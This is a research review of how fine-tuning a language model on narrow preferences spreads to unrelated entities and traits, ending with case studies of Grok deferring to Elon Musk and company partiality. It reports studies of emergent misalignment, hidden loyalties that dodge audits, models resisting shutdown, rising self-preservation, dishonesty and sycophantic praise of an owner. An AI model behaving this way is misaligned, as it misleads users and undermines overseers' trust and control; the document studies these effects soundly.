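A model that has only seen conversations praising A might infer a new fact that they don't state and combine it with what it already knows. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models drew broader conclusions from narrow examples. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that its code was insecure, and one fine-tuned on bird names from the 19th century behaved more generally as if it were living then. Similarly, a model trained to praise A might behave like A's own customer assistant. It could then defend Lind and criticise B, although the training conversations mentioned neither.

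## Training preferences for sports teams, political positions and named figures

Fewer experiments have tested whether attitudes spread than whether facts do. Most of the experiments on attitudes train a model on one kind of preference or opinion and then ask it about politics. They only partly answer the question about companies A and B, because political topics are broader than entities and researchers have no agreed way to measure how closely two topics are related.

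### Southern and coastal sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry (2026) tested whether training a model to prefer a region's sports teams would also shift it toward that region's politics. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 99 examples naming teams from the American South, and another copy on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. Every example paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with just a team name as the answer. Both sets included professional teams and well-known college teams.

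Terry then asked both copies and the base model nine questions that had been fixed in advance. They covered gay marriage, abortion, immigration, the enforcement agency ICE, the right to bear arms, welfare spending, climate change and the two main US parties. Terry told the models to answer each question with only a number from 0 to 9, then recorded the five most probable replies and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

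Neither did. The base model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both trained models spread their probability over more numbers. On some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points, but the two models usually moved in similar ways, with no clear partisan lean. Both supported gun rights, a conservative position, more than the base model did, but they also supported abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE at 0, where the base model gave 5. They occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, where the base model was almost certain to give 9.

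Terry offers two explanations that don't involve regions. One is that the models learned to voice opinions. The base model tends to begin its answers by saying it has none, while every training example asks for a favourite and gets an unhedged reply. A model that no longer avoids taking sides would move away from the midpoint on ICE, whichever teams it had learned to like. This explanation fits the gay marriage result less well, because the base model was already at the top of the scale.

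The other explanation is that training made the models less coherent. Terry took some of the most unusual ratings and asked the models to explain each one 50 times. Some replies defended the rating, but others said it should have been different, argued for the opposite view or made no sense ("Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection"). The trained models also gave muddled explanations for ratings that matched the base model's, whereas the base model almost always explained those ratings clearly. A rating of 1 for gay marriage may therefore be noise.

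The training format suggests a third possibility, which the paper doesn't raise. Each model saw the same question about a hundred times with a different answer each time, so the best it could do was spread its probability over many answers. If that carried over to questions with numerical answers, both models would become less certain about politics.

The two trained models already act as controls for each other. They differ mainly in region, so the lack of a clear difference in their results is weak evidence against the prediction. It is weak because there was one training run per region and only nine questions. Some southern states also have coastlines, so the regions are not fully distinct.

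The design can't show why both models changed. A third copy, trained in the same format on favourite pizza toppings, would help test whether the sports content mattered. If its political answers changed in the same way, sports would be irrelevant. A fourth copy, trained on short factual answers such as the capitals of countries, would separate the effect of giving opinions from the effect of answering in a word or two.

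### Musical taste

Six months later, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provided the closest thing to a non-sports comparison. The researchers fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to questions about music. Two copies trained on 100 questions each. One learned to answer like a conservative, working-class American who loves country music, and the other like a progressive who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. Two more copies trained on 150 questions about musical taste in general. One learned to answer like a snobbish lover of classical music, and the other like someone open to everything.

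They then asked about other subjects, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table averages their published results over ten broad subjects, such as criminal justice, health and education, and over eight everyday ones, such as food and leisure. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Taste in the training data | Broad subjects | Everyday subjects |
|---|---|---|
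| Country | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Classical only | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Open to everything | +0.16 | +0.14 |

The country version moved right on all ten broad subjects, and the hip-hop version moved left on all ten. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, and found much smaller shifts of −0.04 for the country version and +0.02 for the hip-hop version. Gemma's answers to control questions about hobbies and games shifted by up to 0.015, so the hip-hop version's leftward shift is barely distinguishable from drift. The effect was clearer when Gemma had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The base model chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time, the country version 12% and the hip-hop version 54%.

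A preference that seems to have little to do with politics can therefore change a model's political answers in a predictable direction. The most likely reason this failed with sports is that the sports answers reveal so little about the speaker. When asked what to play for children, the speaker in the country version's training data recommends Johnny Cash and "lyrics that aren't filthy", from which a reader could guess the speaker's politics. A reader could infer much less from "Clemson football". To infer conservatism from that answer, a model would have to place the team in the South and then assume that its fans vote like the region as a whole. Models that answer without written reasoning often fail to combine two facts in this way, and here the second is only a loose generalisation.

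The classical version fits this explanation. It moved slightly left on the environment and right on personal relationships, and Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor does not correspond neatly to right-wing politics. However, the music and sports experiments also used different base models, question formats and amounts of text, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

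Graham and colleagues also describe a check, requiring no training, that a researcher could run before an experiment like Terry's. They put five training examples in the base model's prompt, told it to continue with the same values on all topics, and asked the test questions. This often predicted which way fine-tuning would move the model, although it missed most of the rightward shift caused by training on right-leaning economics answers. If five examples about southern teams in the prompt left a model's politics unchanged, a researcher would have less reason to expect a regional effect from training.

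### Slanted answers about one political topic

In an earlier paper, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied whether opinions spread between topics. They used GPT-4 to write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, on one topic and one side at a time, after removing training questions that touched on the other five topics.

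GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left, neutral or right. A topic's score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the effect of training on right-leaning answers about race, with scores calculated from the published shares.

| Topic of the questions | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 change | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 change |
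|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (trained) | −0.83 | +1.34 | −0.82 | +1.51 |
| Economy | −0.66 | +1.34 | −0.78 | +1.62 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | +0.90 | −0.85 | +1.30 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | +0.45 | −0.11 | +0.94 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.16 | −0.52 | +0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.29 | +1.07 |

The spread was large but followed no obvious order of closeness. In Llama 2, answers about the economy moved as far as answers about race, while answers about immigration hardly moved, although most people would probably say immigration is closer to race than the economy is. Starting points explain some of this, because answers that start far to the left have more room to move right. But answers about immigration started near zero and moved only about a tenth of the distance they could have.

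Training on one political topic did not always shift answers on other topics in the same direction. After training on right-leaning answers about immigration, Llama 2 gave fewer right-leaning answers about guns (27%, down from 46%), mainly because more of its answers were neutral. The same training raised GPT-3.5's share of right-leaning answers about guns from 33% to 76%.

These scores probably overstate how partisan the models would sound in ordinary use. The prompt asked for an answer aligned with "a specific political leaning, such as right, left or neutral", so the test partly measured which leaning a model chose when told to choose one. Chen and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might be recognising its own partisan phrases, so they gave the models the Political Compass test, which has 62 questions written by people. The test's own scoring method showed shifts in the same directions. Fine-tuning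 Llama 2 on a general set of instructions moved it left, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain the rightward shifts.

Graham and colleagues included a more direct control for drift. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on balanced answers to the same questions. On new economics questions, the right-leaning copy moved 0.23 to the right and the balanced copy 0.04. On the ten other subjects, the average shifts were 0.20 and 0.05. Subtracting the balanced copy's shift leaves 0.19 for economics and 0.15 for the other subjects, so the effect on subjects such as criminal justice was on average about 80% as large as the effect on economics.

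Repeating the experiment on Gemma showed that the result depends on both the model and the measure. When a language model scored the answers, the balanced version of Gemma moved further right (0.06) than the right-leaning version (0.04), so subtracting the balanced version's shift from the right-leaning version's leaves a net shift to the left. The forced-choice test again showed the expected order, with the right-leaning version choosing left-leaning options least often.

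Some of the preferences trained into GPT-4.1 spread through a shared word. The base model chose "right" 45% of the time when asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Copies trained on right-leaning economics chose it 47–49% of the time, and copies trained on left-leaning economics about 37%. Choices between east and west did not change. An auditor who checked only entities related in meaning would miss this kind of connection, which depends on two senses of the same word.

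Mixing in ordinary examples weakens the effect by varying amounts. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,000 slanted answers about gender mixed with 52,000 general instructions, and its answers on other topics still shifted substantially. When Graham and colleagues mixed economics and general answers in equal numbers, the leftward shift fell by half and the rightward shift by about nine-tenths. They think the rightward shift fell more because it works against GPT-4.1's existing left lean.

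Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry opinions from one topic to another. They used the same six topics and compared neuron activity in left-trained and right-trained versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. About 4% of neurons differed strongly between the two versions regardless of the training topic. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons that had differed for only one topic mainly affected that topic.

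They then froze the shared neurons during fine-tuning, which reduced the spread between topics by 20% on average without weakening the effect on the trained topic. This is similar to the experiment suggested earlier for two shoe companies, in which a researcher stops training from changing whatever the companies have in common. The shared neurons evidently contribute to the spread, but an average of 80% of it remained when they were frozen, so fine-tuning must also produce it in other ways.

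### Companies and countries

Few published experiments train a model to favour one company or country and then measure how it treats similar ones, so the evidence is indirect.

Parikh found that models can acquire brand preferences from training that hardly mentions brands. In 26 of 42 product categories, the brand that 102 models most often picked when giving advice differed from the one they most often named. For example, they named Google and WhatsApp but picked DuckDuckGo and Signal. To find out when this difference appears, Parikh tested saved copies of three open models from each stage of training. The models' probability of choosing the usual pick over the best-known brand rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points during direct preference optimisation (DPO).

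At that stage, one of the models was trained on 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Parikh found only three requests for advice in these 26 categories where the better answer named the usual pick first. The change also affected choices between things that are not brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the same model gave pesto a probability of 5% before any of this training and 67% after preference optimisation.

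Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the AI models that judged which answers were better. For one of the three models, a single judge, GPT-4o, rated all the pairs, and training moved the picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. (Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the pairs.) This could leave a model favouring B, but it isn't entity spillover, because there was no trained brand for the effect to spread from.

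An experiment on online advertising suggests that how the training examples treat a company matters more than how often it appears in them. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a model that favoured one retailer after fine-tuning on 700,000 labelled examples. Removing a random half of that retailer's examples did not reduce the preference. Changing the balance of their labels did, although some differences between advertisers remained.

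The closest test for countries measured how well models imitate the people who live there. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had models answer questions from the World Values Survey as 63 kinds of people from three countries, defined by age, sex and education. They then fine-tuned Bielik 11B, a Polish model, on the five groups it had imitated worst. Its imitation of all five improved, and its average error fell by 16.8%. The groups it imitated worst had been older Americans, but after fine-tuning they were older Chinese people.

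Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning redistributed the errors without removing them. A new set of worst groups does not by itself show this, because once the Americans improved, the next-worst groups would become the worst even if their errors had not changed. Showing that the effect spread would require comparing the Chinese groups' errors before and after training. Even a real change in those errors would not mean that the model had come to like or dislike China, because the test measures accuracy.

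### Groups, politicians and faiths

Graham and colleagues also asked their models eight open questions about groups of people and related issues, such as "What do you think about immigrants?". They asked each question 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was extreme. The base model gave no extreme answers, while the version trained on country music gave them 51% of the time. The rate was 100% for questions about Asian people, 45% for Black people and 20% for Jewish people. Training on musical taste changed how the model treated unrelated groups, but nothing about country music explains the order of these rates. The rates also don't measure warmth, since both hostility and excessive praise could count as extreme.

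Two studies provide the best evidence that a trained preference for one entity spreads more readily to similar ones. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that one model trained to favour a politician also favoured others in 19 of 100 test conversations (perhaps 13 after correcting for judging errors), mostly politicians who resembled the first. Other versions of the model did so at most once each. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that a trained preference for one figure or faith often showed up as a preference for closely related ones.

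These results fit entity spillover better than the political experiments do, because the effect was stronger for entities closer to the trained one. In the political experiments, the shift spread to most issues that divide left and right, and an issue's similarity to the training topic seemed to matter little. For example, after training on country music, GPT-4.1 moved further right on education (0.32) than on cultural taste (0.20), which is surely closer to music. The two patterns are compatible if closeness depends on what the model can infer from the training data. Answers that suggest a conservative speaker might move the model toward every conservative position, while praise for one politician might affect its treatment only of politicians who seem to be of the same kind.

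However, there are too few cases to tell how quickly the effect fades as the resemblance weakens. Suppose a model favours close matches in 20% of conversations and distant ones in 5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 75 conversations for each group, and measuring the effect at several levels of resemblance would take several hundred. The figures would also need to be about equally famous. Otherwise, a model might seem to favour some figures because they resemble the politician it was trained on, when the real reason is that its training data contains more about them.

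## How much of the change does not depend on what was trained

The two sports models gave similar political answers even though they were trained to favor teams from different regions. Some of the change in a fine-tuned model may therefore depend little on which preference its developer chose.

In other cases the content of the training data matters a great deal, but it also affects the model's behavior far outside the data's subject. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or unethical answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original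 model never did.

Hunter and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the training content from those of fine-tuning itself. They studied traits rather than entities, but the same problem arises with both.

### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits. Some come from human psychology, such as narcissism, neuroticism and cooperation. Others matter for AI safety, such as self-preservation and compliance with harmful requests, and a few describe styles of reasoning. The researchers tried to raise each trait in turn, then measured all the others. They used the open chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

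Two of the methods Hunter and colleagues used change a model's parameters. One is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is ordinary fine-tuning on finished answers. They used 50 answers per trait, most of them written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The other method, group relative policy optimisation (*GRPO*), is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own answers instead of another writer's. The model writes eight answers to the same question, and a second language model scores each one for the trait. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

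For comparison, the researchers also tried two methods that do not change the model's parameters. One used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to ask for the trait. The other put eight example answers in the prompt.

A language model scored the answers to at least 100 test questions per trait, and Hunter and colleagues expressed each change in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. They discarded 24 of the 240 trait-raising runs as failures. In the typical remaining run, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target trait. That figure counts rises and falls alike and includes drift and noise, so it isn't comparable with the spillover ratio for B.

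Some of the side effects were large. In supervised fine-tuning, training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations on average, and training it to be cooperative raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

### Which predictions came closest

Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting these changes, using *rank correlation*. To calculate it, they put all the changes in order from the largest fall to the largest rise, once as predicted and once as measured, and checked how well the two orders agreed. When there are no ties, the formula is

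ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of changes and d is the difference between a change's two ranks. Suppose a forecast puts four changes in the right order except that it swaps the first two. Two of the ranks are then off by one, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed one −1 and an unrelated one about 0. Only the order counts, so a forecast can score 1 even if every change turns out twice as large as predicted.

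The table gives the results for supervised fine-tuning, with A as the trained trait and B as any other trait.

| Basis for predicting the change in B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for A | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average change in B when other traits were trained | 0.58 |
| Training the same model on A with GRPO | 0.42 |
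| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 (best version) | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The change in A when B was trained | 0.18 |

The drift forecast for B is almost the same whichever trait the researchers trained, yet it did as well as asking the model to act out the trait. Drift accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranks (the squared correlation).

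The effect of the same training on other models was the best predictor, accounting for about half. It was also the best predictor for GRPO, at 0.63. The models' agreement might reflect something general about how language models learn, but all three also learned from the same 50 answers per trait, and two of them are versions of the same model. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that an answer written to show one trait also hints at others, and they can't separate the effect of those hints from the properties of the models.

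Correlations between human traits predicted the changes less well. Claude Opus 5.5 matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent and based its predictions on correlations found in people, such as that narcissism tends to go with a desire for power. Some predictions were in the wrong direction. For example, training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and more punitive, although the human data suggested the opposite.

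When the trained and measured traits were swapped, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original effects for GRPO, but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning a model to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. These results are compatible with the symmetry of gradient overlap, which holds only approximately and for a single small step.

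Drift can also hide a symmetrical link. Suppose fine-tuning on anything raises trait A by 0.7 and lowers trait B by 1, and training either trait also raises the other by 0.3. Training on B would then raise A by 1.0, while training on A would lower B by 0.7. The results have opposite signs even though the link is the same in both directions. Hunter and colleagues did not subtract drift before making this comparison. They also don't explain why GRPO did better.

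### Changes that most of the training had in common

In Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning on the other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 on average and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Across the 24 traits, this drift closely followed the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation fell to 0.72 after allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. So fine-tuning may undo part of the training that turned the pretrained model into a careful assistant.

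Fine-tuning on neutral data, which were not meant to bring out any trait, had smaller effects. In Hunter and colleagues' three neutral copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the same three traits changed by +0.15, +0.15 and −0.34 on average. Much of the change the trait runs shared therefore did not come from fine-tuning itself. One possible reason is that strongly expressing any trait pulls a model away from its usual restrained manner, whereas giving neutral answers does not.

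The researchers also found a common component inside an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They fine-tuned 24 copies of it, each for a different trait, and measured how each copy's average activations on 50 neutral prompts had shifted. The cosine between two copies' shifts was positive for all 276 pairs, even when the traits seemed opposite. A single direction shared by all the copies made up about half the length of each shift.

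The model that writes the training data can matter even when the data have no particular theme. In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from three other models that had no special instructions. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Llama's traits moved toward Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model.

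### From traits to entities

These figures may not apply to companies or politicians. Certainty or warmth can show in almost any answer, so 50 examples of one trait contain evidence about many others, but a model's opinion of B shows only when B comes up. Drift might explain more or less of the change in how a model treats entities than it does for traits, and we can't tell which from the trait experiments.

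They suggest how drift could reach B. If training a model to praise A makes it more agreeable or less inclined to hedge, it will probably describe most companies more warmly, and this would show up in its descriptions of the control entities.

A change would be harder to detect if it moved the model back toward its pretrained version. Suppose the pretraining text was full of praise for B and said little about C, and later training taught the model to avoid taking sides. Fine-tuning on anything, even soup recipes, might bring back the praise for B without changing the answers about C. Subtracting C's change would not remove this effect, so the effect would look like spillover from A. The observer would need a copy of the model fine-tuned on data that don't favour A to tell the difference.

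The training method probably matters for entities too. The effects of supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same model had a rank correlation of only 0.42. Even if supervised fine-tuning on praise for A does not change how the model treats B, rewarding the model for praising A could still do so.

### Foreseeing side effects

A developer could avoid some of these effects by spotting them in the data before training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can do this, using 64 datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to their content. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

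Machine-learning researchers saw ten examples from a dataset, could choose to read all 150 or so, and picked which of eight behaviours training on it would cause. Ye and colleagues excluded four of the 25 participants for missing an obvious test case, leaving 168 predictions.

In 63% of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset caused. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did so in 86%. Random guessing would have succeeded in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. If only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause counts as correct, the researchers succeeded in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, against 12.5% by chance.

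When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down. About 67% of the datasets caused such resistance, so always giving that answer would have been slightly more accurate than the researchers were. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, this is another change that depends little on the target, and knowing about it in advance may help a forecaster as much as studying the data.

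The 63% suggests that a developer could read every conversation in which a model praises A and still not foresee a change in how it treats B. It doesn't measure how often experts would miss a side effect in ordinary training data, because the datasets ranged from fairly predictable to very hard to predict.

Ye and colleagues also cite a side effect in a released model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, the training of Opus 4.7 covered business skills and robustness against adversarial AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

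After the removal, the model did worse on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating, but did not show Opus 4.7's misaligned behaviours in the simulation. This was not a controlled experiment, since other parts of the training may also have changed.

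### Designing an experiment on A and B

An experiment on entities needs a copy of the model fine-tuned on neutral data as well as control entities. Suppose the training on A produces the same changes as in the earlier invented example, and the experimenter also tests a neutral copy. The figures are changes in percentage points from the base model:

| Entity | Copy trained to praise A | Neutral copy | Difference |
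|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +5 | +35 |
| B | +15 | +8 | +7 |
| Control entities, average | +5 | +4 | +1 |

Subtracting the controls' difference leaves 34 points for A and 6 for B, a spillover ratio of about 0.18. Calculated without the neutral copy, the ratio was 0.29. Four of the ten points that seemed to be spillover to B would have appeared without any training on A.

The neutral data should differ from the training data only in how they treat A. Betley and colleagues did something similar by training other models on secure answers to the same 6,000 coding requests. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. For the shoe company, the same language model should write both sets of answers, at similar length and in an equally cheerful tone. Otherwise, the writers' opinions of B could explain some of the difference.

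Hunter and colleagues' trait runs shared changes that the neutral runs showed only weakly, so it would be useful to train a third copy of the model to praise an unrelated company, such as a piano maker. If this copy's answers about B became just as favourable, the cause would be learning to praise a company, not A's connection to B.

Testing each copy at several points during training would also help. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code, both groups of models changed quickly at first and began to diverge on measures of misalignment only after about 40 steps. An experimenter who stopped earlier might have missed the effect of the insecure code, and one who trained only on insecure code might have mistaken the early change for it.

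The experimenter should also check general abilities, since a damaged model may give odd answers about every company. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Two of these models showed the trained behaviour about equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. In the paper's comparisons, direct preference optimisation usually kept models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did.

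Each kind of training needs several runs, each with a different random order or starting point. When Ye and colleagues trained on the same datasets again, some did not produce the same side effect. Betley and colleagues did five runs for each kind of code, but Hunter and colleagues did only one for each combination of trait, method and model.

Suppose B's net change typically varies by six points from run to run. With one run of each kind, the typical error in the difference between the trained and neutral copies is about 8.5 points, larger than the six-point spillover in the example. Five runs of each kind reduce it to 3.8 points, and twelve reduce it to about 2.4. Asking each copy thousands more questions would measure that copy more precisely but not show whether another run would give the same result.

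## Two deployed models: Grok and Elon Musk, DeepSeek and groups the Chinese government disfavours

In 2025, outsiders reported that xAI's Grok deferred to Elon Musk and that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for groups the Chinese government dislikes. An experimenter can investigate why a model favours B by training a neutral copy and comparing the two. But these outsiders had only the finished models, as is usual with released chatbots, because the company keeps the training data and often the earlier versions.

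### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI, Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Similar searches appeared for questions about abortion, free speech and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango, as The Decoder reported.

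The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok* (2025), reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported and demanding a one-word answer. In its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that it has no personal opinions. It then searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the demand for one word and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

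Willison guessed that Grok looks up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later, on 15 July, xAI gave almost the same explanation. It said the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said so that it can align itself with the company.

If so, the effect spread along a relation, as in the earlier example of A's chief executive. xAI would not have needed to train Grok to defer to Musk, because Grok could learn that xAI made it and combine this with what it had learned about the company's owner.

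A second fault that xAI described at the same time fits this account. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The surname question has nothing to do with Musk, so a general tendency to search for information about itself would explain both faults.

The explanation is also convenient for xAI, which published no training data to support it. Training that rewarded agreement with Musk could produce the same searches, and Grok's visible reasoning can't rule this out, because a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. Grok's response to the "who should one support" question is some evidence against a general rule of consulting Musk, but Willison describes only one run.

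Musk's fame may also explain why Grok looks up his views. He posts often on X about contested subjects, and Grok can search X, so it might look up his posts even if it had no information about who owns xAI. Researchers could test this by telling Grok, in its prompt, that a different company with an equally famous owner had built it. If Grok then looked up the other owner, the cause would probably be its reasoning about its identity. If it still looked up Musk, his fame or training specific to him would be more likely. Comparing Grok with its pretrained version, given the same search tool, could help separate those two causes. Nobody appears to have published either test.

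The system prompt is a less likely cause. The version that Willison got Grok to repeat didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. xAI nevertheless addressed the problem by adding an instruction to the prompt for Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also includes an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity or preferences.

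xAI later said that the searches had stopped. But this doesn't show that the old prompt caused them, since a new instruction can suppress a habit that came from training.

### An unauthorised change to the prompt

In May 2025, two months before these searches, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. An outsider could have attributed this to fine-tuning that made the subject too prominent, a search tool that returned the wrong posts, or a change someone made to the prompt.

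xAI investigated and traced the remarks to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May. Its statement, quoted by IT-Online, says the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish its system prompts so that people could inspect later changes.

xAI could identify the cause because it could check what someone had changed and when. Grok's answers alone could not have ruled out other causes. Outsiders still had to trust xAI's account, and they could not infer the motive from the mechanism. xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

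The explanation for the July searches has weaker support. It is a claim about how the model reasoned, and xAI cited no comparable change that would account for the searches.

Deliberate instructions about Musk are plausible, however. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, on another change to Grok's prompt, which targeted sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

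### Grok after the July fix

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly on X. It ranked him above other public figures regardless of the category, and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025). The posts later disappeared. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model, but some of the questions seemed straightforward, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

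The line xAI had added in July concerned Musk's beliefs, so Grok could follow it and still call him the world's fittest man. Sending the same neutral ranking questions to the model with and without the prompt used on X would show whether that prompt contributed. To test the "adversarial prompting" explanation, someone could replace Musk's name in the original questions with the names of other billionaires. If Grok praised them just as much, the questions probably caused the praise. Neither xAI nor its critics seem to have published such a comparison.

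Finke and Casper provide more systematic evidence about Grok's treatment of xAI itself. They had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Judge models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers registered their method in advance and estimated each company's partiality, which is roughly

(own models on own stories − own models on other stories) − (other models on own stories − other models on other stories)

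The second bracket adjusts for differences in how bad the companies' scandals are. Suppose a company's models score 0.60 on stories about that company and 0.55 on the rest, while other companies' models score 0.45 and 0.55 on the same two sets. The company's partiality is 0.05 − (−0.10), or 0.15. A model that was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else would score 1.

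xAI had the highest estimate, at 0.148, followed by DeepSeek (0.082), Anthropic (0.047) and OpenAI (0.036). Those for Alibaba, Meta and Google were not reliably different from zero. One of the stories was about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. When a prompt asked how a user should respond, Grok 4.3 said that no change was needed and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example.

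Their formula uses other companies' models for comparison, whereas the spillover measure uses the same model before training, so the formula can't show when the partiality arose. They suggest that a company might have intended the partiality or caused it by accident, for instance by training on text written by its own employees. The model might also have developed a goal of protecting its maker's reputation. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they ask the companies to investigate and report on their own practices.

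Two studies from late 2026 looked at Grok's politics, where loyalty to Musk is hard to separate from a general conservative lean because Musk has spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, including in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers.

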